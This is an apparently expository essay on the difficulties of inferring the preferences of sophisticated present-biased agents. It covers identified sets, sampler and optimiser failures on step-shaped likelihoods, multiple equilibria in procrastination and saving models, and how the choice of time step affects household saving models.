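The averaged posterior doesn't rule out x = 11, which is right when the analyst isn't sure whether β is above or below 0.6. But it still has two separate high regions, and its mean, 12.7, is in the lowest part of the dip between them.

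The depth of the dip depends on how much of the prior for β lies above 0.6. With β uniform on 0.58 to 0.70, the support at x = 11 is five sixths of the support at x = 7. With β uniform on 0.50 to 0.62, it is one sixth. If the prior stops at 0.6, the gap returns. Few analysts would bother to defend such small differences between priors, yet they determine whether a middling value for the film is nearly as plausible as the others or ruled out.

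Evans and colleagues replaced each continuous quantity in their model with a grid of values and added up the probabilities exactly. The spacing of such a grid can change the result. With β at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, for example, the support at x = 11 would be two thirds instead of one half, because a person with β = 0.6 is indifferent and is assumed to write.

A report on Saturday 1 also raises the probability that β is at least 0.6 from 0.50 to 0.63, because higher values of β predict that date for more values of x. The size of the increase depends on the prior for x, which is an arbitrary choice.

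In an example from Evans and colleagues, a sophisticated person takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. They found that their model explained the detour best when the café's utility and the strength of discounting were in balance. Someone who cared little for the café would have gone straight for doughnuts, and someone who cared a great deal could have walked past the shop without giving in. The detour alone is therefore compatible with a strong liking for the café and strong discounting, or with less of both.

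### Repeating the same observation

Seeing the same choice repeated does not narrow the estimate of x here, although more data normally would. Suppose the same person faces the same schedule every month for a year and writes on the first Saturday each time. With β fixed at 0.59, every surviving value of x predicts each of those choices with certainty. Twelve likelihoods of 1 multiply to 1, so the posterior is the same after a year as after a month.

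Allowing for recording errors changes this only inside the gap. At the 2 percent error rate, a value in the gap is initially 197 times less probable than a value in either range, and each repetition divides its relative probability by another 197. The probability inside the gap soon becomes negligible, but the two ranges keep their relative weights. If β is unknown but constant from month to month, the dip doesn't change either, because every combination of x and β that fits the first month also fits the rest.

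In economics, the *identified set* is the set of values that fit the observable behaviour equally well. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) describes how more data concentrates the posterior on that set but not on a point inside it. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) work with economic models in which theory supplies only restrictions such as the sign of an effect. They note that all values inside the identified set have the same likelihood, so the data never update part of the prior. They consider this a minor worry when the set is small, but the set here is not small because it contains two ranges centred ten units apart.

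The 34 to 66 split between the ranges is the ratio of their widths under the prior. If the analyst had assumed that no film could be worth more than 15, the upper range would be only 1.44 wide and the split would be 70 to 30 in favour of the lower range. The median would be 7.5 instead of 15.1, and the mean would be 9.0, still in the gap. Observing more identical months would not bring two analysts with these priors any closer to agreeing on which range is right.

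A different schedule of films could separate the ranges, because the person would face different comparisons. Freeman (2016) used the same idea to tell sophisticated people from naive ones by changing the set of dates on which they could complete a task.

### What optimisers do

An optimiser searches for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, usually by following the gradient of the likelihood. In the film problem, the likelihood is constant within each range and in the gap, and jumps only at the boundaries. An optimiser that starts at x = 6, x = 10 or x = 18 therefore finds a gradient of zero, stops, and returns its starting point as the best estimate.

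Bruins, Duffy and colleagues (2015), in *Generalized Indirect Inference for Discrete Choice Models*, met the same obstacle in a common method of estimating economic models. The method simulates people's choices and adjusts the parameters until the simulated choices resemble the real ones. A small change in a parameter usually leaves every simulated choice the same, but occasionally it changes one, so the function to be optimised is a step function. Gradient methods fail on it, methods without gradients are slow, and standard errors can't be calculated from its derivatives.

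Their remedy is to replace each simulated choice with a smooth function of the utilities behind it. This works only if those utilities vary smoothly with the parameters, and a sophisticated agent's don't. At β = 0.59, the Saturday 1 self's cost of waiting drops abruptly from 5 to 2.95 as x rises past 8.47, then jumps to 4.72 at 13.56. Smoothing only the Saturday 1 self's choice would leave both discontinuities in place. The analyst would also have to smooth the later selves' choices, as softmax choice does when the agent expects its later selves to be noisy.

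When the later self of an agent without present bias is about to switch from one action to another, the two actions are equally good for that self, and therefore also for the earlier one. The value of waiting has a kink there but no jump. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) relies on the orderly relation between values and rewards in standard agents. Its method proposes the values of actions and calculates the rewards from them, instead of proposing rewards and solving a planning problem for each proposal. This takes much less computation and makes gradients easy to compute. For a sophisticated agent, the rewards calculated this way could jump wherever a later self changes its choice, because the earlier self is not indifferent at that point.

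### What samplers do

When there are too many unknowns to calculate a posterior directly, analysts usually draw samples from it with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The chain starts at some value. At each step, the algorithm proposes a nearby value and accepts or rejects it according to how probable it is relative to the current one. Over a long enough run, the share of samples in each region approximates that region's posterior probability.

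In the film problem, a chain that starts in the lower range rejects every proposal that lands in the gap, so it can reach the upper range only by jumping at least 5.08 units in a single move. If its proposals have a standard deviation of 1, that happens less than once in five million proposals, even from the edge of the gap. With the 2 percent error rate, the chain can enter the gap, but it accepts only about one in 197 of the proposals that would take it there.

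With a single unknown, larger steps solve the problem. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) explains why this stops working with many unknowns. As their number grows, a sampler has to take smaller steps to keep its proposals acceptable, and the time it needs to cross between regions typically grows exponentially. Jumping directly from one region to another requires knowing where the regions are, and even then most jumps may fail.

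Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method that Bajgar and colleagues use, makes longer moves by treating the current value as a ball rolling over a landscape, pushed by the gradient. On flat ground the ball gets no push, and the method detects a cliff only after the ball has crossed it. *Discontinuous Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for discrete parameters and discontinuous likelihoods* (Nishimura, Dunson and Lu, 2017) shows that the resulting errors do not shrink however small the steps are. In the sampler it proposes, the ball crosses a cliff if it has enough energy and otherwise bounces back. This handles the cliff correctly but doesn't bring the two ranges closer together. With small steps and the 2 percent error rate, the ball would still have enough energy to enter the gap only about once in 197 attempts.

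A stuck chain can appear to have converged, because it explores its own range thoroughly and its average settles. The standard check is to run several chains and see whether they agree. But if four chains start at random among the surviving values of x, there is a 20 percent chance that they all start in the same range, in which case they would agree and miss the other range.

When chains disagree, the usual statistic doesn't show why. *The MCMC convergence graph* (Gu, Lakatos and Hamis, 2026) compares the chains in pairs and links those that agree. Two separate clusters of linked chains suggest two regions, while a scatter of unlinked chains suggests a sampler that is failing everywhere. The method needs at least two chains to land in each region, which in practice takes many more chains than regions.

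Finding both ranges doesn't give their probabilities. *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) points out that chains started at known peaks can describe each peak accurately but get their relative weights wrong. If one chain were stuck in each range of the film problem, pooling the draws would give a 50–50 split instead of 34–66, and a mean of 11.8.

Faster approximations can hide the second range. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises an earlier method for tying its posterior over rewards to one estimate of the agent's values, and so to a single policy, which makes the posterior much too narrow. In the film problem, the Saturday 3 self would wait in the lower range and write in the upper one, so a method that commits to one plan keeps one range and drops the other.

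Several remedies work when the problem is small. The grid that Evans and colleagues used can't get stuck, because it visits every combination of values. But ten unknown utilities with twenty values each give about ten trillion combinations. Drawing utilities from the prior and keeping those that predict the observed choices can't get stuck either. In the film problem, this method keeps 49 percent of the draws after a report on Saturday 1, but the share can fall sharply as restrictions are added. In an oil market model that Read and Zhu cite, only 16 of 5 million draws satisfied the restrictions.

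Their own method first replaces each hard restriction with a gradual penalty, so that a sampler can cross regions the restrictions rule out. It then reweights the draws so that the final sample obeys the original restrictions. They report that the method still works when the identified set is disconnected. It should suit the film problem at β = 0.59, because the Saturday 1 self prefers waiting by only 0.05 everywhere in the gap, so a penalty based on that margin would be tiny.

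Treating β as unknown can also help the sampler. At any β of 0.6 or more, a report on Saturday 1 allows every x of at least 3/β. A chain that can change both quantities can therefore raise β above 0.6, move x across the gap that existed at the lower β, and lower β again. How often it does this depends on how much of the prior for β lies above 0.6.

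## What if several equilibria fit the same parameters?

In the film problem, each combination of β and utilities led to exactly one plan, apart from exact ties, though a tiny change in β could change the plan. When the person has no last date to reason back from, several plans can be equilibria at the same β and utilities. In that case, even an analyst who knew the person's preferences completely could not predict what they will do.

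A more precise estimate of β helps with abrupt changes because it shows which side of a switch point the person is on, but it doesn't help when equilibria coexist. The analyst then also needs *equilibrium selection*, a rule for picking one equilibrium, and different rules can lead to very different inferred utilities.

### A chore with no deadline

Suppose a person can switch to a cheaper electricity tariff on any day they like. Switching takes c = 10 units of effort that day and saves v units on every later day, and δ = 1. The set-up, though not the numbers, comes from *Choice and Procrastination*, where O'Donoghue and Rabin study tasks that take effort now and bring benefits forever after.

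If today's self switches now, it bears the cost of 10 at full weight. If it leaves the job for k days, it counts the cost as only 10β but loses k days of savings, which it values at βkv. It therefore prefers switching now if k is at least

K = c(1 − β)/(βv)

With β = 0.8 and v = 1, K is 2.5. Today's self would rather delay the job by one or two days than do it now, but would rather do it now than delay it by three.

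The person's choice depends on how long they expect a delay to last. Let n be K rounded up to a whole number, which is 3 here. Suppose the selves on days 1, 4, 7 and so on would switch, and all the others would wait. The day 1 self knows that waiting means a delay of three days, so it switches. The day 2 self would face a delay of two days and the day 3 self a delay of one, so both would wait. This plan is therefore an equilibrium.

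The same reasoning works if the selves who would switch are those on days 2, 5 and 8, or on days 3, 6 and 9. There are n equilibria of this kind, and the first action can fall on any date from 1 to n. The person's tastes are the same in all of them, and only their expectations about their own future behavior differ.

O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that the multiple equilibria in this model don't arise from players rewarding or punishing each other for past conduct, as they do in many long games. They also prove that, as long as selves don't randomise, the equilibria differ only in the date on which the person acts. Whether the person ever does a task, and which one they pick from a menu, is the same in every equilibrium. A value learner can therefore rely more on the fact that somebody switched tariff than on the day they did it.

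### Adding a deadline

Suppose the person has to switch by day 20. The day 20 self would switch because it must, and we can count back from there in steps of n. With β = 0.8 and v = 1, the selves on days 20, 17, 14 and so on down to day 2 would switch. The person therefore switches on day 2, and the other two equilibria no longer exist.

The deadline leaves only one equilibrium, but it brings back the jumps. The table shows the date for v = 1 with a deadline on day 20 or day 21.

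| β | n | Date with deadline on day 20 | Date with deadline on day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.833 to 0.909 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.769 to 0.833 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.714 to 0.769 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.667 to 0.714 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.625 to 0.667 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.588 to 0.625 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

As β falls from 1 to about 0.59, the date with the earlier deadline goes 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 2, 6. With the deadline one day later, it goes 1, 1, 3, 1, 1, 3, 7, which has little in common with the first sequence.

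In this model, a deadline's effect on what people do today doesn't fade as the deadline gets further away. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that adding one period can shift the predicted date even when the horizon is more than a thousand periods long. Solving the version without a deadline by moving the last day further and further away would therefore never produce a settled answer. With n = 3, the predicted date would keep cycling through 1, 2 and 3.

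### What one date implies about the benefit

Suppose the analyst knows that β is 0.8, sees the person switch on day 2, and wants to infer v. At this β, K equals 2.5/v. With the deadline on day 20, the person acts on day 2 if n is 2, 3, 6, 9 or 18, since these are the numbers above 1 that divide 18 exactly. The observed date therefore fits four separate ranges of v:

- 0.83 to 2.5
- 0.417 to 0.5
- 0.278 to 0.3125
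- 0.139 to 0.147

If every v from 0 to 5 was equally likely beforehand, the first range gets 93 percent of the posterior probability because it is by far the widest. If the analyst instead gave the same prior probability to each doubling of v, the first range gets about 75 percent and the three lower ranges get the rest.

With the deadline on day 21, the same date fits only v between 0.132 and 0.139. For this person n must be 19, which means they care so little about the daily saving that they would tolerate an eighteen-day delay. Under the uniform prior, the estimate of v is 1.58 with the first deadline and 0.135 with the second. An analyst who got the deadline wrong by a day would misjudge the benefit by a factor of nearly twelve.

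Sometimes the deadline is real and the person knows it. But modellers also impose a last period for convenience, so they can use backward induction. Choukhmane notes that most applications of the β-δ model combine a finite horizon with naive agents, which keeps the model simple. With sophisticated agents, an invented last period implicitly selects one equilibrium, and in this example the selection is arbitrary.

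An analyst who knows only that there is a distant deadline could treat all its possible dates as equally likely. Each of the n equilibria then has probability 1/n, so the likelihood of day 2 is 1/2 for v between 1.25 and 2.5 and 1/3 for v between 0.83 and 1.25, and it keeps falling in ever smaller steps as v decreases. This replaces the separate ranges with a single step function. But it assumes that the person knows the deadline, and a person who was also unsure of it might behave differently.

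### Selves that randomise

Without a deadline, there is also an equilibrium in which every self who still has the job to do acts with probability p = 1/K, provided K is above 1. If today's self waits, the expected delay is 1/p days. With δ = 1, today's self cares only about the expected delay, so it is indifferent between acting and waiting when 1/p equals K. At β = 0.8 and v = 1, p is 0.4.

The jumps disappear when the agent randomises. With v = 1 and a deadline on day 20, lowering β from 0.77 to 0.76 moves the date from day 2 to day 4 without randomisation, but moves the average date only from 2.99 to 3.16 with it.

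The person switches on day 2 if the first self waits and the second acts, which has probability p(1 − p). At β = 0.8, p is 0.4v for any v below 2.5, so the likelihood rises smoothly from zero, peaks at v = 1.25 and falls smoothly to zero at v = 2.5. For the same person, β and observed date, the posterior has four pieces under one equilibrium and a single smooth hump under another.

Repeated observations also become informative. If the person faces many such chores and randomises each time, the average date approaches K = 2.5/v, so an average of 2.5 would point to v = 1. In an equilibrium without randomness, the date might be day 2 every time.

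The next table shows what a switch on day 2 implies under different selection rules, with β = 0.8 and every v from 0 to 5 equally likely beforehand. The last rule assumes the person follows whichever non-random equilibrium is best for their first self. When K is above 1, this is always the equilibrium in which tomorrow's self does the work.

| Selection rule | Values of v that fit day 2 | Posterior mean |
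|---|---|---|
| Deadline on day 20 | four ranges between 0.139 and 2.5 | 1.58 |
| Deadline on day 21 | 0.132 to 0.139 | 0.135 |
| Each non-random equilibrium equally likely | below 2.5, in steps | 1.56 |
| Every self randomises with the same probability | below 2.5, with a peak at 1.25 | 1.25 |
| First self's favourite | below 2.5, all equally probable | 1.25 |

There are reasons to doubt that people randomise in this way, though it would be convenient if they did. O'Donoghue and Rabin set such equilibria aside and note that a long but finite horizon rules them out. With a deadline on day 20, the last self is certain to act, and counting back from that day leaves no self indifferent unless K is a whole number.

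The randomising equilibrium is also fragile. If the person expected their later selves to act with probability 0.41 instead of 0.4, every self would prefer waiting to acting, and none would act. If the person then expected no later self to act, every self would want to act immediately.

It is also not the only equilibrium with randomness. O'Donoghue and Rabin conjectured that it was, without proving it, but the tariff example has others. With K = 2.5, suppose the selves on odd days act with probability 0.8 and those on even days always wait. An odd-day self who waits faces an average delay of 2/0.8 = 2.5 days, so it is indifferent between acting and waiting. An even-day self who waits faces an average delay of 1.5 days, so it prefers to wait. This plan is therefore also an equilibrium, and under it the probability of acting on day 2 is zero. Allowing randomness does not by itself determine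 which likelihood the analyst should use.

Some problems without a deadline have no equilibrium at all. *Doing it Now, Later, or Never* (Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues, 2016) discusses a smoker who on any day would rather quit tomorrow than today, but would rather quit today than never. Each self gets 1 if it quits, 2 if any later self quits, and 0 if nobody ever does. If no self would quit, today's self would rather do it. If exactly one self would quit, the next day's self would face a lifetime of smoking and would quit as well. If more than one would quit, the first would leave it to a later one. No plan is therefore an equilibrium, and the paper shows that letting the selves randomise doesn't produce one either.

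An approximate equilibrium does exist, in which each self may fall short of its best choice by a small amount. In the smoker's case, every self can quit with a small probability equal to the tolerated loss. If that probability is 1 percent, the smoker quits after 100 days on average, and if it is 0.1 percent, after 1,000 days. The predicted quitting date depends almost entirely on how much loss the analyst tolerates.

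Cingiz and colleagues prove that an exact equilibrium without randomness exists if the payoff from acting does not approach a value higher than the payoff from never acting as the action is delayed further and further. The smoker's payoffs violate this condition because quitting in the very distant future is worth 2 and never quitting is worth 0. Ordinary discounting with δ below 1 satisfies the condition when costs and benefits are bounded.

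### Saving with no last period

The best-known results on coexisting equilibria concern saving. Krusell and Smith (2002), in *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, study a sophisticated person with β-δ preferences who lives forever, faces no uncertainty, and decides in each period how much of their wealth to consume. They allow only *Markov equilibria*, in which saving depends on current wealth and nothing else. This restriction excludes plans in which a self reacts to how earlier selves behaved. Krusell and Smith prove that there can still be a continuum of equilibria under this restriction.

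The equilibria they construct look like staircases. A series of wealth thresholds leads up to a resting point, and a person whose wealth is anywhere between two thresholds saves exactly enough to reach the upper one. Two considerations keep each self on the staircase:

- If today's self saved a little more than the threshold, the next self would simply consume the extra. Under the conditions of the theorem, that extra consumption is worth less to today's self than what it gave up.
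- If today's self saved a little less, the next self would save only up to the lower threshold, and the person's wealth would fall a whole step behind.

The second consideration applies only because present bias makes the selves disagree, and without that disagreement there would be no staircase. A self exactly at a threshold is indifferent between moving up and staying put. The self before it strictly prefers moving up, because both periods are in its future and β discounts them equally. It therefore makes sure that the next self has enough to move up.

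Wealth can come to rest at any level where the gross return on saving lies between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ). With yearly periods, δ = 0.96 and β = 0.7, this is a net return between about 6 and 49 percent. With β = 0.95 the range is 4.4 to 9.6 percent, and with β = 1 it shrinks to 4.2 percent.

If the person earns a fixed interest rate within the range, every level of wealth can be a resting point, and many different paths can lead to the same one. Two people with identical preferences and interest rates could therefore hold steady at different levels of wealth, one at $10,000 and the other at $100,000. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the second cares more about the future or fears poverty more. In an earlier version of the paper, Krusell and Smith say they cannot rule out that two identical people in exactly the same situation make different decisions. They add that the model does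 give a definite answer when the horizon is finite.

Several equilibria can exist even without the jumps in these staircase rules. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, work in continuous time, where each decision-maker controls only a vanishingly short interval, and require consumption to vary smoothly with wealth. They find a continuum of possible resting points, each with its own smooth equilibrium policy. Their decision-makers are successive governments weighing the interests of living and unborn generations, but the same mathematics describes one long-lived person whose discount function mixes two exponentials. The theorem guarantees each policy only in some neighbourhood of its resting point.

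Ekeland and Lazrak attribute the multiple equilibria to the governments' inability to coordinate their expectations, and they propose a way to choose among them. Suppose successive governments can reconsider which equilibrium to follow. Once the economy is near a resting point below the top of the range, all later governments would agree to move to a slightly higher one. The same argument then applies to the new resting point, and so on up to the highest level of capital in the range.

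The rule gives a definite answer in their model, but the electricity tariff example shows that it may not elsewhere. When K is above 1, each day's self likes best the equilibrium in which tomorrow's self does the work. If every self could choose again, the job would always be put off until tomorrow, and none of the n equilibria would survive.

In these saving models, the multiplicity matters more when present bias is stronger. In *Being serious about non-commitment*, an earlier paper on the same approach, Ekeland and Lazrak (2006) found that the interval of possible resting points shrinks to a single point as discounting approaches the exponential form. They conclude that the resting point is robust to small departures from constant discounting. Krusell and Smith's range narrows in the same way, but it is still wide at β = 0.7.

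Some predictions hold whichever equilibrium the person follows. *Saving and Dissaving with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cao and Werning, 2018) gives conditions under which the direction of saving is the same in every Markov equilibrium and at every level of wealth. A simple condition involving the interest rate determines whether the person saves or runs down their savings. Krusell and Smith's theorem, by contrast, guarantees each staircase only over a stretch of wealth around its resting point.

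Where Cao and Werning's conditions hold, a value learner could use the fact that someone is saving without first determining which equilibrium they are in. To infer anything from how fast the person saves, it would still need a rule for selecting an equilibrium, unless there were some other reason to think the equilibrium was unique.

### How econometricians estimate when equilibria coexist

Econometricians have faced the same problem for decades in games between firms. If two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one, there may be one equilibrium in which the first enters and another in which the second does. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games* (Blevins and Jeong, 2026) lists the main ways of dealing with this.

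One approach is to compute every equilibrium for each candidate set of parameters. The analyst must still assign each equilibrium a probability before computing a likelihood, and finding every equilibrium may be infeasible. Blevins and Jeong cite a model of price competition that can have hundreds of millions of equilibria. In the tariff example, the non-random equilibria are easy to list, but the earlier table shows how much depends on the probabilities the analyst assigns to them.

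A second way is to impose a selection rule, such as assuming a deadline or picking the equilibrium the first self likes best. This gives a definite likelihood, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the rule is.

The third approach, two-step estimation, infers the equilibrium from the data. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities, as in Tamer and Walker's test, and then looks for utilities that would make those choices the best response to the same probabilities. This avoids having to solve for equilibria. If 40 percent of the people who still have an old tariff switch on any given day, the expected delay from waiting is 2.5 days. An analyst who believes that these people are randomising can conclude that K is 2.5 and, at β = 0.8, that v is 1.

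The first step is often difficult when agents are sophisticated. If everybody switches on day 2, nobody is left to show what the later selves would have done on days 3, 4 and 5. The method needs some people to reach those days, perhaps because an accident stopped them from acting earlier.

Two-step estimation also usually assumes that all the data come from one equilibrium. Suppose that v is 1 for everyone, but a third of the people follow the equilibrium that starts on day 1, a third the one that starts on day 2 and a third the one that starts on day 3. The average switching date is then 2. An analyst who fitted the randomising equilibrium to that average would infer that K is 2 and v is 1.25, overestimating v by 25 percent. With enough data, the analyst could notice the error, because the share of remaining people who switch would rise from a third on day 1 to a half on day 2 and to everyone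 on day 3, instead of staying constant.

The most cautious approach is to report the whole identified set across all equilibria. If selves don't randomise, a switch on day d means that n is at least d, so at β = 0.8, v must be below 2.5/(d − 1). This upper limit is 2.5 for a switch on day 2 and 0.625 for a switch on day 5. The only lower limit is zero, because someone who hardly values the saving could follow an equilibrium with an early date.

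The limits hold without any selection rule and give a single interval instead of four scattered ones, but the interval is not very informative. It still depends on which kinds of equilibrium the analyst allows. If v is 1 and each self switches with probability 0.4, the person will switch on day 5 about 5 percent of the time, yet the limit of 0.625 would rule out that value of v. Once the analyst allows for randomising, a switch on any day after the first shows only that v is below 2.5.

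### How often do equilibria coexist?

Theorems show that equilibria can coexist, but none of the work on saving and procrastination described above measures how often they do for sophisticated present-biased agents. The most systematic recent evidence comes from games between firms. In October 2026, Blevins and Jeong published a numerical search over 100 million combinations of parameters in a model where two firms decide, at random moments, whether to enter or leave a market. They found that there was usually only one equilibrium.

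Multiple equilibria were most common where firms were very patient or the market could not profitably sustain both. They occurred in 16 percent of cases where having two firms was unprofitable, discount rates were standard and the firms could move reasonably often. Blevins and Jeong also derived conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. An analyst can check these conditions from the model's parameters before estimating anything.

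These percentages can't carry over to a game between selves. A firm in their model acts repeatedly and gains when its rival leaves, while a self acts once and shares most of its interests with its successors. The model also gives each firm new private influences on every decision, which the tariff example lacks. Any such percentage also depends on the parameter ranges searched.

When Blevins and Jeong's model had several equilibria, it typically had three. Two were stable and mirrored each other, with one firm or the other dominant. The third was unstable, and the firms behaved alike in it. When Blevins and Jeong simulated data from a stable equilibrium, an estimator that assumed there was only one equilibrium could settle on the unstable one instead. The two-step estimators found the equilibrium that had generated the data, although versions that repeat the two steps did so only when the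 repetition was well behaved.

Even a correct estimate is not enough to predict what would happen under new conditions if those conditions allow several equilibria. Blevins and Jeong show this with a market-entry subsidy whose predicted effect on each firm depends heavily on which equilibrium follows. In the tariff example, suppose a value learner has correctly inferred that β is 0.8, v is 1 and the person follows the equilibrium with a switch on day 2. A simpler form then cuts the bother of switching from 10 units to 8, so K falls from 2.5 to 2 and n from 3 to 2. The person might now switch on day 1 or still on day 2, and their behavior under the old form doesn't show which.

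## How large are the jumps in realistic models of saving?

The examples about films, fines and tariffs use numbers that make a jump easy to show. Economists who simulate household saving with ordinary figures for income, risk and interest have run into the same jumps without looking for them. Laibson and Maxted (2023), in *The Beta-Delta-DELTA Sweet Spot*, measured the problem and traced much of it to the time step, the DELTA of their title.

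In their model, a household starts each period with some *cash on hand*, meaning its savings plus the income that has just arrived. It spends part of this and carries the rest forward:

next cash on hand = R × (cash on hand − spending) + average income + shock

R is one plus the interest rate. The shock is random, averages zero, and represents anything that disrupts a budget, such as lost wages, a medical bill or a broken appliance. The household can't borrow, but after a bad enough shock it can declare bankruptcy, which gives it the same utility as living on a tenth of average income forever.

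In the baseline version, average income is 1 per year and the shocks have a yearly standard deviation of one third. Savings earn no interest, δ is 0.95 per year, and utility is the logarithm of spending. The household is sophisticated, with β = 0.5. Laibson and Maxted chose that value because it is close to a recent estimate and because the model behaves badly there, which makes it a proper test of their remedy. They solve the model by backward induction from a distant last period until the spending rule nearly stops changing.

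With annual time steps, the spending rule has stretches where a richer household spends less than a poorer one, and points where spending drops abruptly. At some levels of wealth, one extra penny would make the household cut its spending for the year by roughly 40 percent. Such behaviour is usually called a "consumption pathology", and few economists believe real households do this.

### Why one more penny can lower spending

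Choukhmane explains the first jump with a three-period model without risk, in which a person receives the same income each period and can save but not borrow. For example (the numbers are not his), suppose income is 1 in each of the last two periods, β = 0.5, δ = 1, savings earn no interest, and utility is logarithmic.

The second self spends everything if its cash on hand is 2 or less. Above 2, it spends two thirds of each extra unit and saves one third. The first self would like it to save more. At the point where the second self starts to save, an extra unit adds utility at a rate of 0.5 if spent in the second period and 1 if kept for the third. The first self discounts both periods equally, so it values the unit twice as much in the third period.

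Each unit that the first self passes on is therefore worth more once the second self has over 2 in hand, because some of it will reach the third period. The rate rises from 0.5 to 0.67 at that point, before β is applied. This gives the first self a reason to save enough to take the second self well past 2, or else not to bother:

| First self's cash on hand | First self spends | Second self starts with | Second self saves |
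|---|---|---|---|
| 4.41 | 3.61 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 4.42 | 3.21 | 2.21 | 0.07 |

An extra 0.01 of wealth cuts the first self's spending by 11 percent and raises its saving by half. Without present bias, spending would not jump, because the two selves would agree on when to start saving.

If there were an earlier self, it would in turn want to push this one past 4.42, where it becomes much thriftier. Choukhmane shows that the jump in one self's saving causes a jump in the value that the previous self gets from wealth. Backward induction repeats this at every step. In Laibson and Maxted's annual model, this produces a series of small waves in spending at low wealth and larger drops at higher wealth.

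### How the error depends on the time step

Laibson and Maxted compare each version of the model with its continuous-time limit, in which the time step shrinks to zero and the spending rule is smooth. Their error measure is the average squared difference between the two yearly rates of spending, taken over all levels of wealth from the bankruptcy threshold to 20 years' average income.

| Time step | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
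|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0075 | 0.3189 | 2.5223 |
| 1/5 year (about ten weeks) | 0.0003 | 0.0502 | 7.7697 |
| 1/10 year (about five weeks) | 0.0001 | 0.0047 | 3.8756 |
| 1/25 year (about two weeks) | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.8111 |
| 1/50 year (about one week) | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0399 |

Since average income is 1, the square root of an entry gives a typical gap in years of income. At β = 0.5 with annual steps, the model's yearly spending is typically off by 0.56 years of income. With two-week steps, the gap is 0.03. At β = 1, the gap is only 0.09 even with annual steps, which is probably why economists paid little attention to the choice of step.

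In the β = 0.3 column, the results worsen before they improve as the step shortens. Cutting the step from a year to ten weeks triples the error and widens the typical gap from 1.6 to 2.8 years of income. A researcher who tried a somewhat shorter step as a check could easily conclude that shortening it was a mistake. Laibson and Maxted find that the rule becomes well behaved at roughly monthly steps when β = 0.5 and roughly weekly steps when β = 0.3.

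These figures describe the spending rule but don't show how often a household would encounter a jump. The measure weights all levels of wealth equally, although an impatient household that earns no interest would tend to run down a large fortune. Squaring also lets a few large drops dominate the average. The 40 percent figure is similarly limited because it applies only to a household whose wealth is at one of the drops.

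### Why shorter steps help

To steer the next self, the current self must predict how much wealth the next self will have. Shocks to wealth make this harder, and they matter more when periods are short. A household's income and spending per period shrink roughly in proportion to the period's length, but the standard deviation of the shock shrinks only with the square root of the length, because independent shocks partly cancel over time.

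Suppose average income is $50,000 a year. With annual steps, the household decides how to spend about $50,000 at a time, and the shock before its next decision has a standard deviation of about $16,700. With steps of 1/25 of a year, it decides how to spend about $2,000 at a time, and the standard deviation is about $3,300. Saving an extra $500 to get the next self's wealth just past some threshold is then pointless, because the shock will probably move that wealth far above or below it.

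An annual model in effect adds up 25 of these smaller shocks, which partly cancel, before the household can decide again. Laibson and Maxted argue that it therefore understates the uncertainty households face from one decision to the next. Yearly risk is the same at every step length, so they removed the jumps without adding risk. When they instead made the shocks shrink in proportion to income as the steps got shorter, the irregularities remained.

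In the continuous-time limit, each self lasts only an instant, and β discounts everything after it. Laibson and Maxted adapt Harris and Laibson's earlier proof that this version has only one Markov equilibrium. The proof constructs an imaginary second household with no present bias and a different utility function, chosen so that both households get the same long-run value from any level of wealth. The imaginary household's problem is an ordinary maximisation with a unique value function, so the present-biased household's value function must be unique too.

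The present-biased household spends ρ/(ρ − (1 − β)) times as much as the imaginary one, where ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, ρ is 1, so at β = 0.5 the present-biased household spends twice as much. The formula requires ρ to be greater than 1 − β, and under that condition spending changes smoothly with wealth, without jumps.

Short time steps also fit the psychological evidence on present bias better than annual steps do. In the paper that Choukhmane discusses, Maxted collects estimates of how long "now" lasts. In one experiment on unpleasant tasks, it lasted about two hours. In another experiment, essentially all the extra discounting happened within a week. In a brain-imaging study, people discounted food rewards by half over an hour. Nobody has found a "now" that lasts a year. These experiments used chores and food rather than household budgets,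 but a two-week step is much closer to their results than an annual one.

The continuous-time version is also quicker to solve than a model with very short steps, and economists have begun to use it in larger models, such as the one in *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy* (Laibson, Maxted and Moll, 2025).

### Where two weeks is not short enough

The steps need to be shorter for some households than for others. The next table gives Laibson and Maxted's error measure at β = 0.5 when they change one feature of the baseline at a time.

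| Change to the baseline | 1 year | 1/25 year | 1/50 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.3189 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| risk aversion 0.75 instead of 1 | 1.2289 | 0.3063 | 0.0097 |
| risk aversion 2 instead of 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| shocks half as large | 0.6619 | 0.2341 | 0.0014 |
| shocks twice as large | 0.0510 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| shocks that can't exceed a fixed size | 0.5045 | 0.0017 | 0.0007 |
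| mild bankruptcy | 3.5798 | 0.0584 | 0.0286 |

If the shocks are half as large, as they might be for someone with a secure salary, the typical gap is still almost half a year's income with two-week steps. With weekly steps, it falls to 0.04 of a year's income.

Risk aversion makes even more difference. In this model it also determines how much the household dislikes uneven spending, and a household that dislikes it strongly won't cut back sharply today just to influence its next self. With risk aversion of 2, the error is small even with annual steps, and smaller than the baseline error for a household with no present bias. The 40 percent drop is therefore specific to one combination of β, risk aversion and income risk. Changing one of these within the range that economists consider reasonable can almost eliminate the jumps or make them much worse.

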